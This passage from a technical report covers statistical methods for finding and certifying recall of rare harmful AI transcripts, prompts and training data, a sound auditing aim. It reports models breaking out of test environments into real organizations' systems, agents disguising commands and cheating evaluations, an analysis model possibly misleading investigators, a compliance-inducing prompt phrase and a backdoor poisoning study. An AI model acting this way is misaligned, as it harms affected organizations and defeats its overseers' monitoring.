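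If unused labels save money, the company should compare the cost of a label with the value of a positive. If finding one more harmful transcript is worth the cost of 50 labels, a simple rule is to stop when no available transcript has more than a 2 percent probability of being harmful.

This cutoff can end a search too early because it does not account for what a label would show about other transcripts. Suppose a group of ten transcripts has a 10 percent chance of being entirely harmful and is otherwise harmless. Considered alone, the first label has a 10 percent chance of finding a positive, a rate of ten labels per positive. But the company would label the other nine only if the first was positive, so on average it would use 1.9 labels and find one positive. The comparison should therefore cover the whole plan for the remaining labels, as ENS does when it scores an item.

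Sometimes positives matter only because they inform a decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose reading another document only if

ρ · EVPI > c,

where ρ is the chance that the document contains relevant evidence, c is the cost of reading it, and EVPI is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. In one test, the decision was whether to file a patent application, and one earlier invention was enough to rule it out. With equal costs for both kinds of error, one version of their rule read 3.3 documents on average and made the right decision 92 percent of the time. A rule that aimed for a recall target read 2,148 and was always right. The new rule came out far ahead after reading costs, but this depends heavily on the assumed price. At that price, reading 2,148 documents cost more than any decision could be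 worth.

The formula can also undervalue decisive evidence. Suppose the company plans to release a model but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its logs contain a kind of harm that should prevent the release. Missing it would cost $500,000, while a needless delay would cost $100,000. EVPI is then 10 percent of $500,000, or $50,000. If the next transcript has a one in 2,000 chance of revealing the harm, the formula gives $25 as the value of reading it. But finding the harm would save the full $500,000, so reading the transcript is worth $250. If an expert charges $50 per transcript, a company following the formula would stop when it should continue.

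A search stopped because of cost can still have low recall. Callaghan and colleagues advise reviewers who stop for this reason to report the likely effect on recall. Before the search begins, a team that plans to do this should set aside part of its labeling budget to measure recall, because the search may otherwise use it all.

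## Proving how much was found

Suppose the company has used its 5,000 labels, found 400 harmful transcripts, and told a regulator that these are at least 80 percent of the harmful transcripts in the pool. It needs evidence for this claim. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) reports that judges have sanctioned litigants for missing their stated search targets.

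The labels from the search can't show how many positives remain, because a long run of negatives may mean only that the search has exhausted one group of positives. A random sample of the unread transcripts avoids this problem, because each remaining harmful transcript has the same chance of being included, however the classifier ranks it.

The sample must also stay separate from the search. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) requires the searcher to decide what to certify before looking at the audit labels, and forbids using those labels to improve it. If the company trained its classifier on positives from the sample, the search would find those positives more easily than others, and the sample would overstate recall.

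### Sampling the unread remainder

An elusion test uses a random sample of the unread items to estimate *elusion*, the share of unread items that are positive. Low elusion does not guarantee high recall. If 2 percent of the 995,000 unread transcripts were harmful, the search would have missed 19,900 harmful transcripts and its recall would be 2 percent.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turn such a sample into a test of recall:

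1. Stop the search. Call the number of positives found F and the number of unread items N.
2. Draw n unread items at random and count the positives among them, k.
3. Find the smallest number of positives that could have been left before sampling if recall is still below the target t. This is K\* = (F + k)/t − F + 1, rounded down.
4. Calculate the probability of drawing k or fewer positives if K\* had been left. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives this probability.
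5. If it is below 5 percent, conclude with 95 percent confidence that recall is at least t.

With 400 positives found and a target of 80 percent, K\* is 101. If the sample contains no positives, the probability in step 4 is about (1 − n/995,000)^101, which falls below 5 percent at about 29,000 labels. The proof therefore needs about 30,000 labels, six times as many as the search.

The test will also usually fail. If 100 harmful transcripts remain, a sample of 30,000 contains three of them on average and has only a 5 percent chance of containing none. Even if the search had found 475 of the 500, a sample just large enough to certify 80 percent recall would have only about a 50 percent chance of containing none of the remaining 25.

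The table shows what smaller samples could certify after a search that found 400 positives. The last column assumes that 100 remain.

| Random labels, all negative | Most positives that could remain | Certified recall | Chance that the sample has no positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2,980 | 12% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 594 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 296 | 57% | 36% |
| 30,000 | 97 | 80% | 5% |

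The test can still pass with positives in the sample if the sample is larger. With one positive, the company would need about 45,000 labels to certify 80 percent.

Proving how much was found can require a lot of reading even in small collections. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When the search had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were unread, and the test had to rule out that three or more of these were relevant. That would require reading about 3,200 randomly chosen documents without finding a relevant one. Across 21 collections, with a target of finding 95 percent of the relevant documents, their test missed the target in 3.3 percent of runs and reduced the reading by 15 percent on average.

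They also tried a version that treats the search's own recent labels as if they were a random sample. It missed the target in fewer than 1 percent of runs and saved 17 percent of the reading. This version is conservative only if the items the search selects are at least as likely to be positive as those left unread. A search that focuses too narrowly can violate that condition. For example, after finding all the fraud, it may select thousands of harmless transcripts about banking while the remaining positives are all elsewhere.

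### Recovering a hidden set of positives

The company could instead draw its random sample before the search. In Cormack and Grossman's *target method*, reviewers label random documents until they have ten positives, then hide those labels from the search. The search stops once it has found all ten by itself.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with 14 hidden positives. Imagine listing all the positives in the order in which the search would find them. The search stops when it reaches the last of the 14. It stops with recall below 80 percent only if all 14 fall within the first 80 percent of that list. Each hidden positive is a random draw from the list, so the chance of this is at most

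0.8^14 ≈ 0.044.

The company can therefore claim at least 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence. Thirteen positives would not be enough, because 0.8^13 is about 0.055, which is above 0.05. The same calculation gives just over 74 percent for the ten positives in the target method. Cormack and Grossman claimed only 70 percent, which requires nine positives.

Recovering every hidden positive is a strict requirement. Lewis and colleagues generalize the method so that the search can miss a few members of a larger hidden set. For r hidden positives and a target t, the search stops after recovering j of them, where j is the smallest number for which

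Σ C(r, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(r−k) ≥ 0.95, summing over k from 0 to j − 1.

C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The table gives j for a target of 80 percent, along with the average recall when the search stops, which is j/(r + 1), and the effort needed to draw the hidden set from the transcript pool.

| Hidden positives | Number to recover | Average recall at the stop | Random labels needed on average |
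|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 28,000 |
| 22 | 21 | 91% | 44,000 |
| 30 | 28 | 90% | 60,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 100,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 316,000 |

With a small hidden set, the search has to go well past 80 percent recall to prove that it reached 80 percent, and the last positives usually take the most labeling to find. Lewis and colleagues measured how much labeling was needed on a sample of about 161,000 news articles. For one subject, the worst of 100 runs with 14 hidden positives needed 14 times as much labeling as the worst run with 30. But the smallest set needed the least labeling for articles about Algeria, which made up 0.24 percent of the collection, because finding each positive by random sampling meant labeling about 410 negatives. In the transcript pool, it would mean labeling about 2,000, so the smallest set would probably need the least labeling there too.

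A higher recall target requires even more labels. Certifying 95 percent recall takes at least 59 hidden positives, or about 118,000 random labels. The recall certificate in *SemReuse* (2026), a system that reuses earlier results when it filters text with a language model, likewise needs a larger audit sample as the target approaches 100 percent or positives become rarer.

Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating recall to within five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, rather than proving a minimum, requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. At 1 percent prevalence, that means labeling 38,500 documents. At the transcript pool's prevalence, the same formula gives 770,000, although the true number is lower because the sample would contain a large share of the pool's positives.

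### Checking until the test passes

Reviewers often test a random sample, resume the search if the test fails, and test again later with a new sample. Each test has a 5 percent chance of passing when recall is just below the target. If recall stayed there, the chance of passing at least once would be 23 percent in five independent tests and 40 percent in ten. A company that reports only the final test would still claim 95 percent confidence.

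The same bias affects a search that stops when its estimated recall reaches the target. Suppose a random sample contains ten positives, and the search stops when it has recovered five of them. The estimated recall is then always 50 percent, but the true recall averages 5/11, or about 45 percent, because the search stops early in runs where, by chance, it finds the sampled positives sooner than the other positives.

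Lewis and colleagues avoid this by calculating the confidence for the stopping point itself. The company can check after every label whether the search has recovered all 14 hidden positives, because recovering them all is the only event that can end the search, and the calculation already accounts for it.

The simplest correction for repeated elusion tests is to fix the number of tests in advance and divide the permitted error among them. With five tests at 1 percent each, a sample with no positives would have to contain about 44,000 transcripts instead of 29,000.

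An *anytime-valid* test allows the searcher to look at the results after every label without fixing the number of looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that recall is 80 percent or less. Suppose the company pauses its search and draws random positives one at a time, checking whether the search had already found each one. It starts with $1. When the search had found the positive, the money grows by a factor of 1.125, and when it had not, the money halves. If recall is exactly 80 percent, the average factor is

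0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,

so the bet makes no profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, and it is smaller still if recall is lower. The company can stop as soon as it has $20 and claim more than 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence.

With these stakes, the company would need 26 recovered positives in a row, or 32 if there was one miss. If it bet everything each time, a recovered positive would multiply the money by 1.25 and 14 in a row would be enough, but one miss would end the test. Random positives take just as much work to find even though the company can stop at any time. If the search resumes after a failed test, recall changes, so the company must start a new bet and account for having made more than one.

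Callaghan and Müller-Hansen check their test repeatedly as the sample grows, and acknowledge that they don't formally correct for this. In six simulated scenarios, the rate of stopping too early was still within 0.2 percentage points of the intended 5 percent, probably because positives in the sample count as found, so a sample that fails the test also raises recall. The result is reassuring for a single growing sample, but does not justify testing new samples until one happens to contain no positives.

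### Guarantees based on a judge's scores

Another approach uses a judge model's scores to select a set of items that contains most of the positives. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, developed a method of this kind, called SUPG, for problems such as finding hummingbirds in nine months of video:

1. The judge, or *proxy*, scores every item in the pool.
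2. An expert labels a random sample that favors high scores. An item's chance of selection comes mostly from the square root of its score, but a tenth of the draws ignore the scores.
3. The method weights each label to undo the uneven sampling.
4. It picks the highest score threshold at which estimated recall, minus a safety margin, still meets the target.
5. It returns every item above the threshold, plus the positives from the sample.

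Taking the square root of the judge's scores limits their influence on the sample. A transcript with a score of 0.81 is 90 times as likely to be picked in a score-based draw as one with a score of 0.0001. Sampling in direct proportion to the scores would make it 8,100 times as likely.

In principle, the guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but the threshold is lower and the returned set contains more negatives. In practice, the safety margin relies on the central limit theorem, so it is reliable only for large samples. Kang and colleagues found it adequate with more than 100 labels, but it can still fail when positives are rare. Suppose the judge gives 100 of the 500 harmful transcripts scores near zero. With 5,000 labels, the 500 draws that ignore the scores would include 0.05 of these transcripts on average. Nearly every sample would therefore contain none of them, and the method would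 wrongly treat the low-scoring part of the pool as free of positives.

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, deliberately caused this kind of failure. In a set of 50,000 images, of which 0.1 percent were positive, they relabeled 100 images with neighboring scores as positive. SUPG then missed its recall target more than 75 percent of the time, depending on where those images ranked, although the permitted rate was 10 percent. The change was artificial, but a judge that overlooks one kind of harm could have the same effect.

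The BARGAIN method replaces the central limit theorem with a betting test valid for samples of any size. The basic version for recall draws a uniform random sample, keeps the positives, and tests whether enough of them score above a threshold. It therefore works like the hidden set and needs about as many random positives. When it has too few, it can meet the recall target only by returning nearly everything.

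Zeighami and colleagues prove that when positives are few, any method that samples high-scoring items more often and guarantees recall on every possible data set must have low precision. They therefore offer a version that assumes positives are concentrated at high scores. It looks for a cutoff below which fewer than 2 percent of items at any score are positive, and guarantees recall only among the items above it. The table shows precision with 400 labels, a recall target of 90 percent, and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent.

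| Data set | Prevalence | SUPG | BARGAIN, uniform sample | BARGAIN, density assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 90.3% | 0.1% | 97.8% |
| OntoNotes | 2% | 13.2% (missed the target) | 2.5% | 28.0% |
| Tacred | 2% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 22.0% |

The density assumption causes few problems on these data sets because few positives have low scores. But when Zeighami and colleagues raised the cutoff from 2 to 5 percent on OntoNotes, the method began to miss its target. The assumption is much riskier for the transcripts. Even the set the loose judge filter would flag is only about 1 percent positive, and the guarantee would not cover any kind of harm that the judge overlooks.

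### Estimating from an uneven sample

AutoStop, the stopping rule that samples more heavily from the top of the ranking, estimates the total number of positives by weighting each one it samples by the inverse of its chance of selection. A positive with a 50 percent chance counts as two, and one with a 1 percent chance counts as 100. Bron and colleagues describe an optimistic stopping rule that uses the estimate itself and a cautious one that uses the upper end of its confidence interval.

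AutoStop's estimate is correct on average if every item's chance of selection is known and above zero, but it can be badly wrong in any one search. Suppose 100 harmful transcripts near the bottom of the ranking each have a 0.1 percent chance of selection. About 90 percent of the time, the sample will contain none of them, and the estimate will leave out all 100. Otherwise, each one in the sample will add 1,000 to the estimate, which brings the average to the correct 100. When the sample contains none of these transcripts, a confidence interval calculated from it won't account for them either. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) also notes that such estimators depend on choosing suitable selection probabilities.

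### What labeling errors do to a certificate

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. Suppose the experts mislabel one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts as harmful. A random sample of 30,000 would then contain about 30 false positives, compared with three truly harmful transcripts if 100 remain in the pool. The elusion test would fail almost every time, even if the search had found every harmful transcript.

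Labeling errors would also put harmless transcripts in the hidden set. At that error rate, experts would reach 14 apparent positives after about 9,300 labels, but nine of them would be harmless. The search would then have to continue until it had found all nine, which it would be unlikely to rank highly. Lewis and colleagues warn that a single coding error can have large consequences when the search must recover every hidden positive.

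Giving apparent positives a second reading, as recommended earlier, solves most of this problem with little work, because the sample of 30,000 would contain only about 33 of them. Overlooked positives are more dangerous because they make the test easier to pass. If the experts miss 30 percent of harmful transcripts at random, a sample with no apparent positives has to contain about 41,500 transcripts instead of 29,000. If they consistently miss one kind of harm, no sample size will help, because they will label those transcripts harmless in both the search and the audit.

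The certificate therefore covers recall of what the labeler counts as positive. This matters most when a language model does the labeling. *CascadeFilter* (2026), a method for cheaper filtering with language models, guarantees agreement with its reference model. The guarantee extends to the true labels only if the user can bound how often that model is wrong. In tests of *Uber-Join* (2026), which uses a language model to match records between tables, 96 to 99 percent of the matches the model accepted were correct. The method's true precision fell below the target only when the target was 95 percent or higher, close to the model's own precision.

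### Claims the company can afford

Many reviewers do not describe what they might have missed. Of the 96 reviews in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* that excluded records automatically, only seven discussed the biases or limitations of doing so. The company cannot certify 80 percent recall within its budget, but it can make several weaker claims.

Once a second expert has confirmed the 400 positives, the company can state, without a random sample, that the pool contains at least 400 harmful transcripts. If it then reads 1,000 random unread transcripts and all are harmless, it can also say with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.3 percent of the unread transcripts are harmful. This may satisfy a regulator who wants to know how often the model fails, although it implies only that recall is at least 12 percent.

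The company could also certify recall within the 50,500 transcripts that the loose judge filter flags. About one in 103 of these is harmful, so finding 14 harmful transcripts for a hidden set would take about 1,440 random labels on average, leaving about 3,560 labels for the search. If the search recovers all 14, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that recall within the flagged set is at least 80 percent. That lower bound falls to 70 percent if the search recovers 13, and to 61 percent if it recovers 12. A search with 95 percent recall in the flagged set would recover all 14 about half the time.

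This certificate does not cover harmful transcripts that the judge failed to flag. If the company had good evidence that the judge flags at least 90 percent of all harmful transcripts, it could claim an overall recall of 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. But measuring the judge's sensitivity on this pool would require finding positives by random sampling from the whole pool, which takes about 2,000 labels per positive. The company would have to use an estimate from other data and say so.

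Finally, it can check whether the search found harmful transcripts that were discovered another way, such as through user complaints. Users tend to report the kinds of harm that are easiest to notice, so finding only five of 20 such transcripts would be a clear warning. Finding 18 would not prove 90 percent recall, because the complaints are not a random sample of the harm.

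## Finding rare harmful outputs in evaluations and logs

The company already has its million transcripts, so it only has to read them. A team that tests a model before release starts with a list of prompts, so it must generate the responses as well as label them. It can also send the same prompt many times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request 99 times and comply once.

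Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability p. If the responses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in N responses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Failure probability | 5 responses | 150 responses | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 78% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 63% |

Many prompts that look safe in a short test eventually produce harmful output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) mainly aim to estimate how often each prompt fails rather than find harmful outputs, but they also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely response, 1.6 percent of the requests produced harmful output. After 10,000 random responses, 74 percent had done so at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the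 share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

A log usually contains one response to each prompt, so it can miss these failures too. If every harmful transcript in the company's pool came from a prompt with a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful response, the 500 harmful transcripts would imply about 50,000 such prompts, of which about 49,500 happened to get a harmless response. Searching the log can find harm that occurred, but finding the prompts that could cause harm next time requires generating new responses.

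### Choosing which prompts to sample again

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tests whether a few responses per prompt can show where to look for more failures. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, answered 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on risks named in regulations and policies. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate run, 150 times. A *hidden failure* is a prompt that produced no failures in the five-response run but at least one in the 150-response run.

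| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, first run | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, second run | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed in the first run | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed in the second run | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts with no failure in the first run | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Sampling five responses per prompt was enough to measure the overall failure rate, but it missed about half of the failing prompts for Qwen and nearly three-quarters for Gemma.

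Broadwater and Broadwater then ranked the prompts that had not failed:

1. They turned each prompt into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and added 35 simple text features, such as length and punctuation.
2. They divided the prompts into five parts, keeping prompts with the same intent together.
3. For each part, they trained a classifier on the first five responses to the prompts in the other four parts. The classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees.
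4. They used it to score the prompts in the part they had left out.
5. They ranked all the prompts with no observed failure by score and checked the top 10 percent against the run of 150.

Keeping similar intents together prevents the classifier from recognizing a prompt just because it trained on a reworded version. It also makes the test harder than a real search, in which the team could use every known failure.

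The top tenth contained 201 of Qwen's 790 hidden failures, or 25.4 percent, and 40 of Gemma's 214, or 18.7 percent. A random tenth would contain 10 percent on average. Simpler rankings did nearly as well:

| Ranking | Qwen: hidden failures in top 10% | Gemma: hidden failures in top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% |
| Longest prompts first | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Logistic regression | 16.3% | 15.4% |
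| Average similarity to the five closest failing prompts | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| Share of failing prompts among the 20 nearest neighbors | 23.2% | 18.2% |
| XGBoost, embedding and text features | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| XGBoost, all features | 25.1% | 20.6% |

The best few methods differ too little to choose a winner. For Gemma, the 95 percent interval around 18.7 percent is 13.4 to 23.6 percent. A team can reasonably start with similarity to known failures, which needs only stored embeddings and no training.

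Most hidden failures still fall outside the top tenth of the ranking. For Gemma, finding each hidden failure took about 2,100 responses, even with the selected prompts. A team could reduce this number by moving on from a prompt as soon as it fails, instead of always generating 150 responses.

In a smaller test on 313 prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the top tenth of the ranking contained 3 of 21 hidden failures when Qwen had no safety instructions and 1 of 2 when it had them. These numbers are too small to show whether the ranking works on this benchmark.

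### Many responses to a few prompts, or a few to many

Sampling 150 responses to each of a random tenth of the prompts is a weak baseline. For Qwen, a tenth is 493 prompts, so the follow-up takes 73,950 responses. That is enough for 15 more responses to every prompt that had not yet failed. Spreading responses evenly finds more failing prompts than concentrating them at random, because each additional response to a prompt is less likely than the one before to reveal its first failure.

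The table compares the three plans for prompts with a given failure probability, assuming the ranking puts 25.4 percent of such prompts in the top tenth regardless of the probability.

| Failure probability | 150 responses to a random tenth | 15 responses to every prompt | 150 responses to the top-ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 54% | 25% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 14% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.5% |

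Under this assumption, the ranked plan is better only for prompts that fail less than about 2 percent of the time. The true threshold could be lower, because the ranking probably favors prompts that fail often. Broadwater and Broadwater do not claim to have found the best way to divide the responses.

They also ranked the prompts only once. An active search would use each new result to choose the next prompt. Unlike in the searches described so far, the searcher could sample the same prompt again, so each harmless response should lower the prompt's score without removing it from the pool. Suppose the classifier gives a prompt a 2 percent failure probability, and the team gives this estimate as much weight as 50 responses. After 50 harmless responses, the estimate falls to 1 percent, and another prompt may become the better choice. After a failure, the team would stop sampling that prompt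 and raise the scores of similar ones.

This loop might help most with a model like Gemma, for which the classifier had only 84 failing prompts to learn from. The hidden failures it found would become new training examples. But the search could also focus too narrowly on prompts similar to known failures, so some responses should still go to prompts unlike any of them.

### When one false alarm counts as a failure

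The two AIRBench runs produced about 1.8 million responses in total, far too many for people to read, so GPT-4o-mini served as the judge. To check it, one of the two researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing its verdicts. The researcher and the judge agreed on 80 percent, with a kappa of 0.60. Measured against the researcher's labels, the judge caught 76 percent of the failures, and 81 percent of the responses it flagged were failures.

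Those error rates cannot apply to the full experiment. They imply that the judge flagged 17 (16 percent) of the 104 responses that the researcher considered safe. In the full runs, it flagged only 7.5 percent of Qwen's responses and 0.63 percent of Gemma's. The 200 responses must have included an unusually high share of difficult cases.

Even a very low rate of false alarms can matter, because one false alarm in 150 responses makes a safe prompt count as a hidden failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 at random, 14 percent of safe prompts would appear to fail. Only 3.8 percent of Gemma's unresolved prompts appeared to fail, so random false alarms must have been rarer than about one in 3,900 safe responses.

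Consistent errors are harder to rule out. The judge may mark safe answers to certain kinds of prompts as harmful, and the classifier would then learn to find those prompts. Some of the measured success could come from predicting the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. A team can check this by having an expert read one flagged response for each failing prompt, which would take only 201 readings for Qwen's top tenth.

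The results come from two small models at a low randomness setting, and the classifier was trained on prompts from the same benchmark. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that the ranking may not carry over to ordinary user traffic, and that a low score does not show that a prompt is safe.

### Sampling responses that differ from each other

Once a team has chosen a prompt, it can also look for failures more efficiently among the possible responses. Most random responses to a harmful request are near-identical refusals, which tell the reader nothing new. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a method called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which drops redundant responses before the model finishes writing them. To produce 16 responses, it works as follows:

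1. Generate the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses.
2. Keep a varied set of 256 and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 of those and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and extend each by up to 256 tokens.

At each selection, the method looks for the set A with the highest value of

average quality of the responses in A + λ × average distance between pairs in A.

Quality is the typical probability that the model assigned to each token, so incoherent text scores lower. Distance compares the model's internal representations of the responses, and λ sets the weight given to variety. Finding the best set would take too long, so the method adds one response at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible score. The selection doesn't use a judge, so a judge's blind spots cannot affect it.

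Hajra and colleagues tested four models on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the average share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response. Diverse beam search, an older method, builds several responses in parallel and penalizes wording they share.

| Method | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | 45% | 70% |
| Diverse beam search | 43% | 61% |
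| PDPS | 83% | 96% |

Generating all 1,024 responses in full averaged 96.5 percent, only slightly better than the 64 selected responses. In timing tests on two of the models, PDPS took 8 to 29 percent as long as generating the full 1,024.

PDPS saves more reading than computing. A run that ends with 64 responses generates up to 106,000 tokens, including its 1,024 short beginnings, which is as many as about 208 complete responses of 512 tokens each. At equal compute, PDPS should therefore be compared with about 208 ordinary responses, which would succeed somewhere between 70 and 96.5 percent of the time. But if an expert has to read every response, PDPS reduces the number to read from 208 to 64.

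The variety also seemed to help fix the model. Hajra and colleagues trained one model to avoid the unsafe responses that each method had found, then tested it with 64 ordinary responses per prompt. The share of prompts that produced an unsafe response fell from 75 percent to 24 percent with examples from PDPS, to 36 percent with those from ordinary sampling, and to 41 percent with those from diverse beam search.

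The method did worse on a more resistant model, Qwen3-32B. On one benchmark, the model complied at least once on 56 percent of prompts with 1,024 ordinary responses, 43 percent with 64 PDPS responses, and 15 percent with 64 ordinary responses. Adding a short phrase that invited the model to comply raised the rates for 64 responses to 100 percent with PDPS and 99 percent with ordinary sampling. Changing the prompt therefore had a much larger effect than changing the sampling method, and almost eliminated the advantage of PDPS.

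PDPS also relies on unsafe responses being clearly different from safe ones. They usually are when the safe response is a refusal. But medical advice with one dangerous dose may look almost the same as correct advice, so the method could discard it as redundant.

### Searching transcripts that already exist

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Positives were therefore about one in 23,500, nearly 12 times rarer than in the transcript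 pool. A random sample of 5,000 runs would have had about an 80 percent chance of containing none of the six.

Anthropic started the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The task was easier than finding harmful advice because a model can attack a real system only if it can reach one, and an internet connection leaves searchable traces. Four of the six runs also came from the same test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. After finding one of these four, a searcher could find the others by reading every run of that test, but would miss the remaining two runs, which came from different tests.

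User complaints would not have helped, because neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the attack. OpenAI's disclosure served as a seed by showing Anthropic what kind of event to look for.

The first search missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents to do the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while collecting material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident in it, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

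The overlooked transcripts were apparently not among the 141,006 runs. If so, a better ranking of those runs would not have found the fourth incident, and a recall certificate for them would not have covered it. A company should therefore check how it assembled the pool before labeling transcripts from it. For example, it can compare its list of transcripts with an independent record, such as network logs or computing bills.

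### AI agents as searchers

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They delegated most of the analysis to other agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect.

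Positives were not rare in this pool, since about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack. The difficulty was understanding what had happened. The investigation is still useful evidence about AI agents as searchers, because METR describes how they failed:

- One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.
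- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The agents often adopted the point of view of the transcript they were reading. One described an attempt to insert malicious code, hidden behind a harmless description, without making clear that it was malicious.
- They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

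The third failure is the most serious for a search because an analysis agent that accepts a model's own account of its behavior will consistently miss cases where the model justified what it did. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR estimates that in about 7 percent of them, an agent had disguised a command it was running. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but a searcher who reads only transcripts could miss a more careful disguise.

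METR judges that people could not have done the same work in the time available. It estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

Informal searches can also supply seeds. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases from METR's own tests, where METR found more than 100 solutions that cheated and kept only the most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent also searched public documents and found 24 incidents, 21 of them in Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models. Of those, 13 involved Mythos Preview and seven involved Opus 4.7. These counts depend on which incidents each document described, so they can't be used to determine which model misbehaves more often.

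### Single passes and adaptive searches

These projects differ in whether a label changes what the search looks at next.

| Project | Pool | How it chose what to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million conversations | A single pass, with one model filtering and another grading |
| Broadwater and Broadwater | Prompts with no observed failure | One ranking, trained on labels from the first five responses |
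| Hajra and colleagues | Possible responses to a prompt | Repeated selection for quality and variety, without labels |
| Anthropic | 141,006 test runs | A search by AI agents, with no ranking method given |
| METR | Over 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts | Analysis by AI agents, with people checking some passages |

The ranking by Broadwater and Broadwater comes closest to active search, but it stops after one round. AI agents can adapt by choosing what to open next based on what they have just read, but this is looser than a search in which every expert label updates the scores of the whole pool. An agent's decisions are also harder to repeat or check than a ranking.

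We could combine the two approaches on the million transcripts. AI agents could look for the first examples of each kind of harm and explain why each one seems harmful. Experts would confirm or reject each example, and the confirmed ones would seed an active search.

Before relying on the agents, the company could test them on harmful transcripts it knows about. It could mix 20 of these into a few thousand ordinary ones, remove any notes that mark them, and count how many the agents report. The 20 should include cases where the model gave a plausible excuse for its behavior, since METR's agents did worst on these.

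## Finding rare harmful items in training data

Harmful examples in training data can cause a model to produce harmful outputs, so a developer may want to find and remove those examples before training the next model. The next model will learn from any example the search misses, so misses matter more here than in a search of logs, where they only make the count too low.

### How much recall is enough

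Suppose the data contains M harmful items, and up to r of them could stay without doing noticeable damage. The search then needs a recall of at least

1 − r/M.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of r for one kind of harm. The researchers planted documents that taught a model to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, so success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of that text.

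If the data contained 2,500 such documents, a search with 90 percent recall would leave 250, enough to affect the model. The table shows the recall needed to leave no more than 100.

| Planted documents | Left after 90% recall | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The developer doesn't know M, so it can't tell which row applies. It also can't realistically certify that it has reached 96 percent recall, because that requires at least 74 randomly drawn positives. With 2,500 positives among 410 million documents, finding 74 would mean labeling about 12 million random documents.

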